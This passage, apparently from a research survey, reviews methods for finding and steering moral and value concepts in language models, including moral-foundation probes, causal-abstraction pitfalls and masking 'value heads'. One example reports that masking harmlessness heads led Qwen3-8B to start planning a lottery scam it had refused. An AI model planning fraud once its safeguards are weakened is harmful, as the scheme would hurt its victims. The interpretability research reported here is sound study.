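The original 200 examples contain ten quiet positives and ten talkative negatives, so the researcher could also compare only examples with the same amount of talk. A linear probe might find a without this comparison, because a separates the labels perfectly and b doesn't. But real activations are noisy, so a probe can gain accuracy by using b as well. If talk had appeared in every positive and no negative, the examples would have fitted a, b and a + b equally well, and no analysis of them could have told the three apart.

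Balancing the examples controls only for rival concepts that somebody has thought of. The 160 new examples might still all differ in a third respect, such as whether a reader would approve of the scene.

Successful steering is also not enough to identify a concept's direction, because different directions can have the same effect. If an activation has three neurons and the network's later layers ignore the second, adding (0.8, 5, 0.4) changes the output in the same way as adding (0.8, 0, 0.4), although the two vectors point in very different directions. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves that infinitely many equivalent directions exist whenever the later layers respond to fewer dimensions than the activation has. The proof treats the effect of steering as linear, which is a good approximation only for small changes.

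They also compared two ways of finding a direction, the difference in means and the direction in which activations vary most. For sentiment in a Llama model, the two results had a cosine of −0.54, so they pointed in partly opposite directions, yet steering with either one produced outputs with similar sentiment scores. This is hard to interpret, because two directions that barely affected sentiment would also produce similar scores.

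### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in networks so small that they could check the possible explanations one by one. One network, with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. The hidden neurons would represent different things in each case.

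Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. They found 85. For each circuit, they listed the logical operations that its neurons could consistently stand for, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

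As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same neurons for many tasks.

These counts come from toy networks, and they don't prove that every network has several valid explanations. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that large language models may be different, but they think anyone who relies on that assumption should justify it.

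They also consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This is easy to accept for XOR, because there are only four input combinations and all the explanations give the same output for each. But a concept of flourishing applies to an unlimited number of situations. Two explanations that match on every tested situation may differ on the next one, and then it matters which one is right.

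### Causal abstraction and the choice of mapping

The search that starts from an algorithm draws on a theory called causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the theory to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. There must be a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, such that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

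*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic. Someone who adds 27 and 64 by hand adds 7 and 4, gets 11 and carries the one. To test whether a language model does this too, a researcher runs it on 27 + 64 and on 18 + 11, which has no carry. The researcher then takes the part of the model's activation on 18 + 11 that they think represents the carry and puts it into the run on 27 + 64. If that part does represent the carry, the model should now answer 81 instead of 91. The share of such swaps that give the predicted answer is called interchange intervention accuracy.

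Researchers usually swap activity along chosen directions in activation space rather than a set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network trained to look at two pairs of objects and decide whether both pairs match or both differ. No group of neurons represented whether a given pair matched, but researchers found that information when they rotated the activation space, which means measuring the same activations along new axes. Whether a network implements an algorithm therefore depends on which mappings between the algorithm and the network's activations researchers allow.

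If one allows any reversible mapping, the answer is nearly always yes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. Besides the network's success at the task, the theorem has four assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activation.
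- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, the theorem holds because each input produces a distinct pattern of activations. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then act as a lookup table, linking each pattern to the value the algorithm would have computed and to an activation that produces the required answer. The match then comes from the mapping and is very little evidence about the network.

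In practice, the mappings could match an algorithm to a network that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used a task in which a language model has to complete a sentence with the right name. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, for example, the model should name "Juana" as the recipient. With a flexible non-linear mapping, they perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to untrained language models with random weights. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model.

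The theorem shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned mapping would work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on names it had not been trained on, its accuracy was low, so testing on unfamiliar inputs is a useful check. Testing on new sentences with familiar names was not enough, because the mappings for random networks passed that test.

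The obvious remedy is to allow only linear mappings, to which the theorem doesn't apply. This restriction is partly justified because information that a linear mapping can extract is also easy for the network's later layers to use. But it misses any concept that the network represents nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend the restriction when there is reason to think the concept is represented linearly, and otherwise see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

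Linear mappings can also make a model appear to use a concept that it doesn't use. *Parasite Features* describes an ordinary language model to which someone adds a neuron that outputs −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. Nothing in the model uses this neuron. The model also has a direction that makes the next verb singular or plural. A researcher can take the value along the diagonal between this neuron and the verb direction from a sentence about a woman and put it into a sentence about a man. Because the diagonal lies partly along the verb direction, the swap moves the activation towards a plural verb, so the model appears to use gender to choose between "is" and "are".

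If the verb reading starts at −1 for singular, this swap raises it to 0, the border between singular and plural. A linear mapping that can stretch the space as well as rotate it can push the reading over the border. *Parasite Features* proves that such a mapping exists whenever one direction separates the inputs into two groups, another direction controls the output, and the groups are far enough apart relative to the spread within them. The two directions can be unrelated. Under stricter conditions, a rotation alone is enough.

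The carry in addition may be a real case of this. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99 per cent of two-digit additions right, but researchers who used only rotations had failed to find the carry in it. A slightly more flexible linear mapping seemed to succeed, because swapping the part it identified changed the answers as predicted. Yet when Sutter, Yao and colleagues ablated that part, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. They concluded that the mapping had combined two unrelated directions, one that reflects whether there is a carry and one that shifts the answer by ten. The ablation is strong evidence for this but not proof, because language models sometimes compensate for damage.

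A value concept could produce the same illusion. One direction might distinguish honest stories from dishonest ones, and another might make the model's replies sound frank. A mapping that joined them would pass a dependence test based on swaps even if the model never used the first direction to decide how to reply. Allowing only linear mappings or rotations rules out the worst cases, and ablation and unfamiliar inputs can catch some of the rest. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) examines which changes of representation are guaranteed to preserve an abstraction, but it assumes the correct abstraction is already known, and a researcher looking for a value doesn't yet know it.

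### Cases that nobody has labelled

Balanced examples and carefully chosen mappings can only settle what a concept implies for the kinds of situation researchers have tested. Extending the concept to new kinds of situation is the problem of concept extrapolation.

It is not obvious what would count as a mistake in applying a concept. Geiger and colleagues hold that a part of a system represents something only if it carries information that the system uses and can also misrepresent the thing. Suppose a network's concept of flourishing agrees with human judgement in every test except one, where it also applies to a town full of actors paid to look happy. We could say that the network misapplied the human concept, or equally that it correctly applied a slightly different concept that includes the actors.

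Geiger and colleagues discuss the same ambiguity for algorithms. A network that departs from one algorithm on a single input perfectly implements another algorithm that includes the exception. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, partly because simpler algorithms tend to be better at predicting what the network will do. That is sensible when the aim is to understand a network, but less reassuring if the network will act on its concept, because the exception might be the case that matters.

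Human concepts have gaps of this kind too. For most of history, a person whose brain stopped working soon stopped breathing, and their heart stopped soon afterwards, so nobody needed to decide which of these counted as death. Mechanical ventilators could keep the heart beating after the brain had stopped working, and doctors and lawmakers had to decide whether such a patient was dead. Earlier uses of the word "death" could not have settled the question, because they fitted both answers.

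People can use their own reactions to extend a concept to new cases. Someone who imagines a strange new way of living can notice whether it appeals to them or disgusts them, and reactions like these helped form their idea of a good life. A network that learned about flourishing from text has only descriptions of such reactions, which is a reason to trust its extrapolations less. But some alignment researchers think current language models already extend human moral judgements to new cases quite well. People's reactions also differ, so a model's verdict could be closer to one person's considered opinion than another person's verdict would be.

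When people have not decided how to judge a case, it has no correct label, and no set of examples can show which of a network's concepts is right. A researcher can at least find some of these cases early by looking for situations where the candidate directions give different scores and asking people about them. With the directions a and a + 0.8b, the search would find speeches about flourishing in places where nobody flourishes, which are easy to label. A happy life spent entirely inside a simulation would be much harder to label.

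## Probing studies of moral and value concepts

Researchers who look for values inside language models have mostly started with cases that people agree about, because cases such as a happy life inside a simulation are hard to label. Two of the main studies take their labels from Moral Foundations Theory, which was developed by Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists. The theory divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (which covers purity and disgust), and some versions add liberty. The theory is convenient for probing because psychologists have already written and tested short scenarios for each foundation. Not all psychologists accept it, however, and a rival account holds that moral judgements are all based on perceived harm.

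### Directions built from short scenarios

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for five moral foundations in 14 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion weights. They started from a published set of one-sentence scenarios, such as a girl laughing at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. They then used a language model to write more in the same style, for a total of over 200 per foundation. 39 people rated a mixture of old and new scenarios for moral wrongness, and the two groups of scenarios had similar average ratings, at 3.45 and 3.31 out of five.

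The control scenarios, similar in number, show somebody breaking a social norm without doing anything immoral, such as by wearing pyjamas to the office. At each layer, the direction for care is the difference between the mean last-token activations for the care scenarios and for the social-norm scenarios. Both sets describe odd behaviour in the same kind of sentence, so the subtraction cancels out those properties. Cruelty is more serious than odd clothing, though, and the subtraction doesn't remove that difference, so each direction may partly represent serious wrongdoing in general.

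Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, used a tighter control, pairing each moral sentence with a neutral one matched for length, structure and topic. The main experiments trained a linear probe for each of six foundations, including liberty, at each of the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. Each probe used 32 sentence pairs for training and eight more for testing.

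### Reading the foundations in new text

For every foundation, a probe reached 100 per cent accuracy at some layer, and no probe in the small model scored below 87.5 per cent. But each foundation had only 16 test sentences, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79 per cent.

In a harder test, Yu and colleagues applied their directions to Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. For each foundation, such as care, they compared the scores of posts about it with those of non-moral posts. They measured separation as the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's, divided by the typical spread within a group. In the seven models trained only to predict text, the separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority had the highest median, at 0.39, and loyalty the lowest, at 0.24.

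These differences are small, although Yu and colleagues call the foundations "highly separable". If the scores in two equally large groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the best possible cutoff sorts 58 per cent of posts correctly at a separation of 0.39 and 64 per cent at 0.71, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These figures are also slightly inflated, because each foundation's result comes from the layer that best separated the same posts.

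Some of the gap between the two studies' results comes from their test material. Reblitz-Richardson's test sentences came from the same matched collection as the training sentences, whereas Reddit posts are messy. Reading a post at its last token may also miss a moral point made earlier in the post. The directions pass the reading test in both studies, but the Reddit result is a better guide to how they would perform on ordinary text. That result is too weak for judging individual posts.

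### Control tasks and selectivity

High accuracy can also come from the probe itself. Reblitz-Richardson's probes each have 2,049 adjustable numbers and learn from 64 sentences. With so many more numbers than examples, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of its training sentences, including a random one.

In a control task, researchers retrain a probe on random labels as a safeguard. The labels must follow a pattern that the probe could memorise. If each sentence were labelled by its own coin toss, no probe could beat 50 per cent on new sentences, and the comparison with the original probe would be uninformative.

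Suppose a set of sentences about honesty describes events in 40 settings, such as a shop, a hospital and a bus. The researcher tosses a coin for each setting and gives every sentence from that setting the same label. A probe trained on these labels can do well on new sentences only by remembering which label each setting received. If the same kind of probe scores 95 per cent on honesty and 55 per cent on the random labels, its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is 40 points, and honesty is probably easy to read from the network.

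Neither study ran a control task. Reblitz-Richardson came closest by training the same probes on earlier versions of the model. Their average accuracy was 51 per cent on the version with random weights, 73 per cent after 1,000 steps of training and 97 per cent after 5,000. An untrained network already gives different words different activations, so probes that worked merely by memorising words would have succeeded on the random version too. The probes must therefore rely on something the network learned.

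The network may still have learned something fairly simple, mostly to group together words that people use when discussing right and wrong. The probes were already 94 to 100 per cent accurate at the first layer, where the network has had little chance to combine words into a meaning.

Yu and colleagues have less need of a control task, because subtracting two averages leaves little room for memorisation and the Reddit posts came from a different source than the scenarios. It would be more useful to compare their directions with ones built from shuffled scenarios. Each activation contains thousands of numbers and each model has dozens of layers to choose from, so some meaningless directions would also separate the posts slightly. The comparison would show by how much, which is important to know when a real direction is this weak.

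### Whether the foundations are distinct

A direction for care could pass the reading test even if the network had only one concept, "this is about morality". To check, Reblitz-Richardson compared the six probe directions in the small model. Their average cosine was about 0.26, so the directions were clearly different but overlapped. As a simple model, suppose each direction has length 1 and is the sum of a shared part and a private part, with the private parts perpendicular to the shared part and to one another. The cosine between any two directions is then the squared length of the shared part, so the shared part has length √0.26 ≈ 0.51 and the private part is longer, at √0.74 ≈ 0.86.

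Comparing moral text with neutral text could itself create a shared part. To check this, Reblitz-Richardson built six more probes in the same way for concepts such as tense, sentiment and grammatical correctness. Their average cosine was only 0.013, so the shared part of the moral directions is unlikely to come from the method. It might represent emotional charge instead of morality, which Reblitz-Richardson did not test. Reusing one set of negative examples for every concept can still make directions more similar. When six non-moral concepts were all compared with the same 40 neutral sentences, the average cosine rose to 0.53.

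To compare foundations with each other, Yu and colleagues subtracted one foundation's average from another's instead of using social norms. Some pairs hardly differed. The separation between loyalty and authority was between 0.06 and 0.27 in all 14 models, which allows at most 51 to 55 per cent accuracy under the same bell-curve assumption. The separation between sanctity and authority was larger in one Llama model, at 0.82.

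Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care and fairness belong together because both protect individuals, while the other three foundations, including authority, hold groups together. Neither study found this grouping. Yu and colleagues found that fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of their 14 models, and Reblitz-Richardson found the same order in a different model using cosine similarity. If a developer retargeted a system at fairness and the network's nearest concept was partly about following rules, the system might become more obedient than fair.

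Conflicts between moral foundations are even harder to locate. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on 15 kinds of dilemma, including conflicts between care and authority, such as a nurse giving a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. On average, the directions for the two foundations in conflict accounted for only about 12 per cent of the squared length of the dilemma's direction, compared with 4 per cent for unrelated foundations. The rest may represent the conflict itself, or just the more narrative style of the dilemmas.

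Yu and colleagues also looked for smaller components of each foundation, using existing sparse autoencoders for four models. At every fourth layer, they picked the ten features whose directions were closest to that of each foundation. GPT-5.1 described the features from the web passages that activated them most, and human reviewers corrected about 8 per cent of the descriptions. Some features divide care sensibly, with separate ones for physical suffering and emotional distress. Others are doubtful, such as an "authority" feature that responds to mentions of assistants, including an assistant professor, and a "fairness" feature that responds to the quality of medical evidence. No feature received a confident label of loyalty.

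### From abstract descriptions to concrete situations

A developer would probably describe a value in general terms and need the resulting direction to work in particular situations. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works in six models with 3 to 9 billion weights. The study covered ten values, including equality, integrity, courage and curiosity, and less obvious ones such as rest. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones. Zhang and colleagues collected a short explanation of every sentence and had GPT-4o score each word from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brought the value to mind. The probes learned to predict those scores from activations.

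They then applied the probes to stories about concrete events and to reasoning about decisions. One story never uses the word "curiosity" but describes children who find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. In all six models, probes tended to score higher on texts about their own value than on texts about the other nine. This is good evidence of transfer and of some specificity, since a probe for values in general would score equally on all ten.

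The labels in *BACH-V* are a weakness. In one published example about patriotism, GPT-4o gave "loyalty" a score of 3, but it also gave 3 to "understand" in the phrase "I understand this sentence to mean". The sentences about a value also had to contain its name. A control task would be especially useful because a probe that predicts scores word by word can learn a lot about vocabulary. *BACH-V* doesn't include one, though its comparison between values rules out the simplest kinds of memorisation.

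A probe's direction can also transfer to a new kind of text when its cutoff doesn't. When Reblitz-Richardson applied the foundation probes to stories about dilemmas, the moral version of a story scored higher than the neutral version in over 95 per cent of pairs for every foundation. But the probes classified the stories poorly when they used cutoffs learned from plain statements, and those for loyalty and authority did little better than chance. The change in style had shifted all the scores, so a monitor that raises an alarm at a fixed score would have failed.

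The choice of examples also affects which direction is found. Reblitz-Richardson built a second set of directions from 30 published scenarios, using the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2. Their cosine similarities with the directions from the original sentences were between 0.07 and 0.21. Some disagreement was inevitable, because an average over five scenarios per foundation is noisy. Even so, two researchers looking for fairness could end up steering with very different directions.

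### What steering changed

Yu and colleagues had models rate moral statements from 1 to 5 on a questionnaire. They added each foundation's direction to the activation at the end of an item, in amounts up to a fifth of the activation's usual length. They calculated an average rating from the model's probabilities for the five answers, then fitted a straight line to the results at seven steering strengths. For 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the average rating rose in a nearly straight line with steering strength in at least one layer.

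The slope for the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B was 1.42, so the strongest steering raised the rating by about 1.42 × 0.20 ≈ 0.28 points. For the corresponding version of Mistral, it raised the rating by about 0.52 points. Steering at these strengths did little damage to general performance, lowering scores on a broad knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models given the test.

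The straight lines are weaker evidence than they seem. In almost any smooth system, a small push in any direction changes the output in proportion to the size of the push. A random direction would raise the rating at some layers and lower it at others, and Yu and colleagues reported the layer with the steepest rise. Many random directions might therefore pass the same test, but Yu and colleagues did not try any. They also reported results only for the foundation they steered, so they can't rule out that the direction simply made the model choose higher numbers, which would raise every foundation's rating.

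Yu and colleagues' second questionnaire gives better evidence. It measures a different set of values, and its scoring subtracts each model's average rating, so a general preference for high numbers has no effect. They chose the layer beforehand, using the first questionnaire. Steering away from authority and towards care should raise scores on concern for others and lower scores on tradition and conformity. Scores moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases, although these cases overlap because some scores are combinations of others. Answers to a question about political views moved as predicted in only 4 of 14 models.

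Steering with the combined directions of the ten SAE features had a larger effect than steering with the original direction in 17 of 20 comparisons. In one Llama model, though, it also lowered the score on the knowledge test by about 3.4 points, compared with 0.6 for the original direction.

In *BACH-V*, steering changed whether models judged an event relevant to a value and which of two actions they chose in a story, but not how they judged abstract descriptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors, but their choice of texts gives a simpler explanation. They left out events on which the model was already nearly certain, whereas almost all the abstract descriptions were clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant. Steering that multiplied the odds of answering "relevant" by 2.7 would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 73 per cent, but a probability of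 99 per cent only to 99.6 per cent, so it could have a large effect on the events and almost none on the descriptions.

These experiments partly pass the dependence test, but they show only that adding a direction can change an answer. A network may respond to an added direction that it doesn't normally use. Ablation would be more informative, especially of attention heads or vectors linked to a particular value. Reblitz-Richardson ablated the foundation directions in the 7-billion-weight model and found that this harmed performance more on text about the matching foundation than on other text. That study had no comparison with random directions either, and Reblitz-Richardson treats the result as preliminary.

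### What post-training changed

Developers usually take a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and train it further to follow instructions and give acceptable answers. Yu and colleagues tested both versions of seven models. All five foundations were already readable in every base model, so the later training did not create them. The early rise in Reblitz-Richardson's probe accuracy fits this result. The result is mildly encouraging for Byrnes's plan, which needs a concept of human flourishing to form before the system is capable enough to resist changes. However, a network may learn to recognise moral language long before it has a usable version of that concept.

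Further training affected the models differently. It increased the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B and the separation for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral. In the smallest Qwen model, it reduced all five separations, by between 0.09 and 0.34. Training also made the directions more consistent in Llama 3.1 8B, where moral posts scored below non-moral ones at 33 per cent of layers on average in the base version and 4 per cent after further training.

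The effect of steering also changed. The slope rose from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral, but fell to between a quarter and a half of its earlier value in the four Qwen models. The trained Qwen models may depend less on these concepts, or they may be more certain of their answers, which would make them harder to steer for the reason given above. Results from the question about political views support the second explanation. Steering noticeably changed the answer in three base Qwen models, but in the trained versions the slope was zero to three decimal places.

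None of these studies attempted the pressure test of training a model against its own probe readings. Some readings still changed considerably when developers trained the models, even though the developers were not trying to change the probe scores. A reading calibrated on one version of a model therefore needs to be checked again after any further training.

### Measuring expressed values without opening the model

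Questionnaires can also measure values without access to activations. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 language models and converted the answers into scores on ten values, such as power, tradition and benevolence. They also scored about 95,000 participants in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes, on the same values.

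The models were much more alike than people are. Most were further from the nearest national population than any two national populations were from each other. Differences in average values accounted for about 92 per cent of the squared distance, and differences in how much the answers varied accounted for the rest. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less in their answers than the people of any country in the survey.

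Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have internal value systems. Their results are good evidence that models have stable tendencies in what they say about values. Probing cannot provide that kind of evidence. For example, authority was the easiest moral foundation to decode from Yu and colleagues' base models, but that doesn't mean those models favour authority.

A model's answers to a questionnaire reveal little about how it produces them. A model might agree that compassion is important because its concept of care affects the answer, or because training rewarded agreeable replies to such questions. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could ablate the care direction, repeat the questionnaire, and compare the results with those from ablating random directions. Even a clear result would not show whether care governs the model's choices as well as its statements.

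## Experiments that remove or strengthen a located value

Ablation tests whether part of a network is necessary for a behaviour, and steering tests whether adding activity along a direction is sufficient to produce it. Several recent studies have run one or both tests on values, and their results are easy to overinterpret.

### What removing and adding can show

Strengthening a component can change a model's honesty even when removing it doesn't, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose a model has two components that detect false answers, and either one can stop the model from giving them. Ablating one changes nothing because the other still works, but strengthening either might make the model more truthful. In contrast, ablating the components a model needs for grammar prevents it from giving any coherent answer, including an honest one, but strengthening them won't make it more honest.

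According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, ablation suggests necessity only for the kind of inputs tested, and steering suggests sufficiency only in a particular context. Steering may also bypass whatever normally produces the activity, in which case it reveals little about that mechanism.

Average results don't show how often a component is both necessary and sufficient for the same answer. Suppose ablating a component breaks 60 of 100 correct answers, and restoring it in a disrupted network recovers 60 of the same 100. The component could be both necessary and sufficient for as few as 20 of the answers or as many as 60. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, therefore scores each example separately and reports the share that passes both tests.

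Side effects are hard to avoid. When concepts overlap in superposition, changing one also changes others, as *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out. In the three-colour example, adding red would lower the readings for the other two colours. A large push can also put the network in a state it would never reach by itself. If an ablation damages the model's general ability, the model's honesty score may fall simply because its answers no longer make sense.

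A direction that has no effect when used for steering may still be good for reading the concept. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), which compares models of different sizes and at different stages of training, argues that representations become readable before they affect behaviour. It uses the simplest intervention available, adding a probe's direction at one place in the model, so a more elaborate intervention might still work where this one fails.

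### Masking the heads that predict a value

An attention block contains many attention heads that work in parallel, each bringing in different information from earlier in the text. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for "value heads" in six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families. The six dimensions they covered were honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

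For each dimension, the researchers ran a model on questions with ready-made answers, recorded every attention head's output at the last token, and trained a linear probe for each head. The honesty examples came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, each with true and false answers. For harmlessness, they used pairs of replies and treated the one that people preferred as harmless. For the other four dimensions, they used human ratings from 0 to 4. In Qwen3-8B, fewer than 3 per cent of heads had probes that were more than 80 per cent accurate for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness or coherence.

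Ma and colleagues then masked the 15 per cent of heads with the most accurate probes, multiplying their output by a small number such as 0.001. The model answered test questions in this state, and another language model judged the answers. For comparison, they masked the same number of random heads. The scores for Llama 3.1 8B are the share of answers that the judge considered honest, helpful and so on:

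| Dimension | No masking | Random heads masked | Value heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Helpfulness | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Coherence | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Harmlessness (JailbreakBench) | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Complexity | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Verbosity | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

For honesty, the necessity score is 1 − 0.14/0.61 ≈ 0.77 for the value heads and 1 − 0.41/0.61 ≈ 0.33 for the random ones. Masking random heads can therefore produce a substantial part of the effect, but not all of it. Masking the honesty heads did more harm than random masking in all six models, and the difference was still statistically significant when Ma and colleagues repeated the random masking five times.

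The harmlessness results are weaker. On JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, masking a random set of heads lowered the score of Llama 3.2 3B from 0.59 to 0.24, while masking the harmlessness heads lowered it only to 0.34. That random set was unusually damaging, as the average over five random sets was 0.44. In Yi-1.5-9B, the score fell from 0.46 to 0.36 with random heads masked and to 0.37 with harmlessness heads masked. The difference between random and harmlessness heads was not significant in either model. Ma and colleagues also describe the harmlessness of Yi-1.5-6B as collapsing entirely, although on one set of requests it fell only from 0.11 to 0.07.

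The labels are also doubtful measures of values. TruthfulQA tests whether an answer is true, but an honest person who believes a myth will repeat it. In one published example, Yi-1.5-9B wrote that both halves of an earthworm cut in two would probably survive. After steering, it wrote that the far half would eventually die. The new answer is better, but there is no sign that the model was lying before. Coherence, complexity and verbosity are qualities of a text that people wouldn't usually call values. Helpfulness ratings may also partly reflect how well a reply is written.

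The choice of labels can affect which attention heads are identified. Ma and colleagues first compared texts rated 4 for coherence with texts rated 0 or 1. When they left out the texts rated 1, the new ranking of heads in Llama 3.1 8B correlated only weakly with the original (r = 0.24). Masking the new top heads raised the coherence score to 0.85, whereas masking the original ones had lowered it to 0.22. The heads identified for helpfulness changed much less.

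The judge saw each answer without the question, which makes it harder to tell a dishonest answer from a confused one. In another example, Qwen3-8B refused to design a lottery scam until Ma and colleagues masked its harmlessness heads. It then began to plan the scam, but also repeated a sentence word for word. The heads may have contributed to the refusal, but masking them may also have damaged the model's writing.

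Ma and colleagues checked for general damage by measuring how well four of the models predicted ordinary text. The results were identical to two decimal places with no masking, random masking and value-head masking. This is hard to believe, because suppressing 15 per cent of a model's heads should change its predictions at least slightly, and even random masking made its answers noticeably worse. The most likely explanation is that the masking wasn't active during this test, in which case we don't know how much general damage it causes.

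Heads for different values also overlap heavily. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 15 per cent for each value is about 154 heads, and honesty and harmlessness shared 95 of them. Two random sets of that size would share about 23. Ma and colleagues' mathematical argument for combining interventions depends on the overlap being small, so it doesn't fit their data well. Masking the heads for any one of honesty, harmlessness or helpfulness also affected the other two.

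A shared head can still represent two values separately. In the heads that honesty and harmlessness shared, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, about 94 degrees apart on average. Masking a whole head removes both directions, so ablating only one would be more precise. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which also used TruthfulQA, found that the causal effect of its correctness representation fitted within five dimensions in the models it tested. It measured this by swapping activity along different numbers of directions, because steering and ablation cannot show how many dimensions a mechanism uses. If Llama's honesty representation is similarly small, masking 154 whole heads removes far more than necessary.

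Strengthening the heads had smaller effects than masking them. Ma and colleagues computed a difference in means for each value head and added it while the model ran. In the three larger models, this raised honesty scores by 3 to 7 percentage points and changed harmlessness scores by −1 to 3 points. They didn't compare these changes with steering along random directions.

In Yi-1.5-9B, steering raised the complexity score from 0.76 to 0.86, even though masking the complexity heads had not lowered it. Those heads were apparently sufficient but not necessary for making answers more complex. Steering Qwen3-8B towards all six dimensions at once raised honesty from 0.74 to 0.82 on one set of questions and lowered harmlessness from 0.70 to 0.66. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't completely establish causality.

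### Controlled examples and a measured push

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) were more careful with their examples in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*. Their method, ConVA, uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, power, tradition and benevolence. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides.

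When Jin and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o for sentences for and against security, many of the sentences in favor were about digital or financial security. The lists of the 25 most frequent words in each group had only three words in common. A direction built from these sentences could easily represent computers or money rather than the value itself.

The researchers therefore had GPT-4o write 100 varied positive examples and then rewrite each one so that the character acted in the opposite way, keeping the situation and sentence structure as similar as possible. "Family" and "financial" then appeared often in both groups. Only 8 of the 25 words on each list were absent from the other, with "safe" and "secure" among those found only on the positive list. Three people checked a sample and found that 95 to 99 per cent of the texts fitted their labels.

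At each layer, Jin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on these examples. They used its weights, scaled to length 1, as the value's direction. Unlike ordinary steering, ConVA calculates how far to push each activation. Let s be the classifier's score before it converts the score to a probability, |w| the length of its list of weights, and P₀ the probability that the push should reach. The smallest sufficient push is

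(ln(P₀/(1 − P₀)) − s)/|w|.

For security in Llama 2 7B, P₀ was 0.975, which requires a score of 3.66. If an activation scores −1 and |w| is 2, the push is 4.66/2 = 2.33. If the score is already above 3.66, there is no push. ConVA applies this rule to every token in every layer where the classifier is over 90 per cent accurate, except the last five layers, because pushing there tends to make the text less fluent. The push raises the classifier's score by design, so whether it worked can only be judged from the model's replies.

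GPT-4o wrote 100 questions for each value, such as whether to take a risky job that might bring success, and judged which side the replies favoured. Three people also rated a sample of replies from Llama 2 7B. They found that ConVA produced the intended value in 79 to 87 per cent of cases, compared with 47 to 52 per cent for adding a fixed difference in means and 30 to 43 per cent for telling the model to hold the value.

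Steering with ConVA severely damaged the model's general ability. Its score on four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 47.6 to 27.2 per cent, close to the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing. Jin and colleagues added a gate, a separate classifier that turns ConVA off when a question is unrelated to the value, and the score recovered to 45.5 per cent. But the gate leaves steering on for questions about values, where good reasoning matters most. At least 97 per cent of the steered replies were fluent, but this doesn't show that their reasoning was intact.

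ConVA never ablates a direction, so it provides evidence only that its directions are sufficient, not that they are necessary. Its directions for security and self-direction are similar, although Schwartz's theory puts these values in conflict. Jin and colleagues conclude that the model's understanding of values differs from people's. The similarity could also come from the examples. GPT-4o's positive texts all endorse a value and its negative texts all reject one, so every direction may share a component for endorsing something.

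### Values shown unprompted and values shown on request

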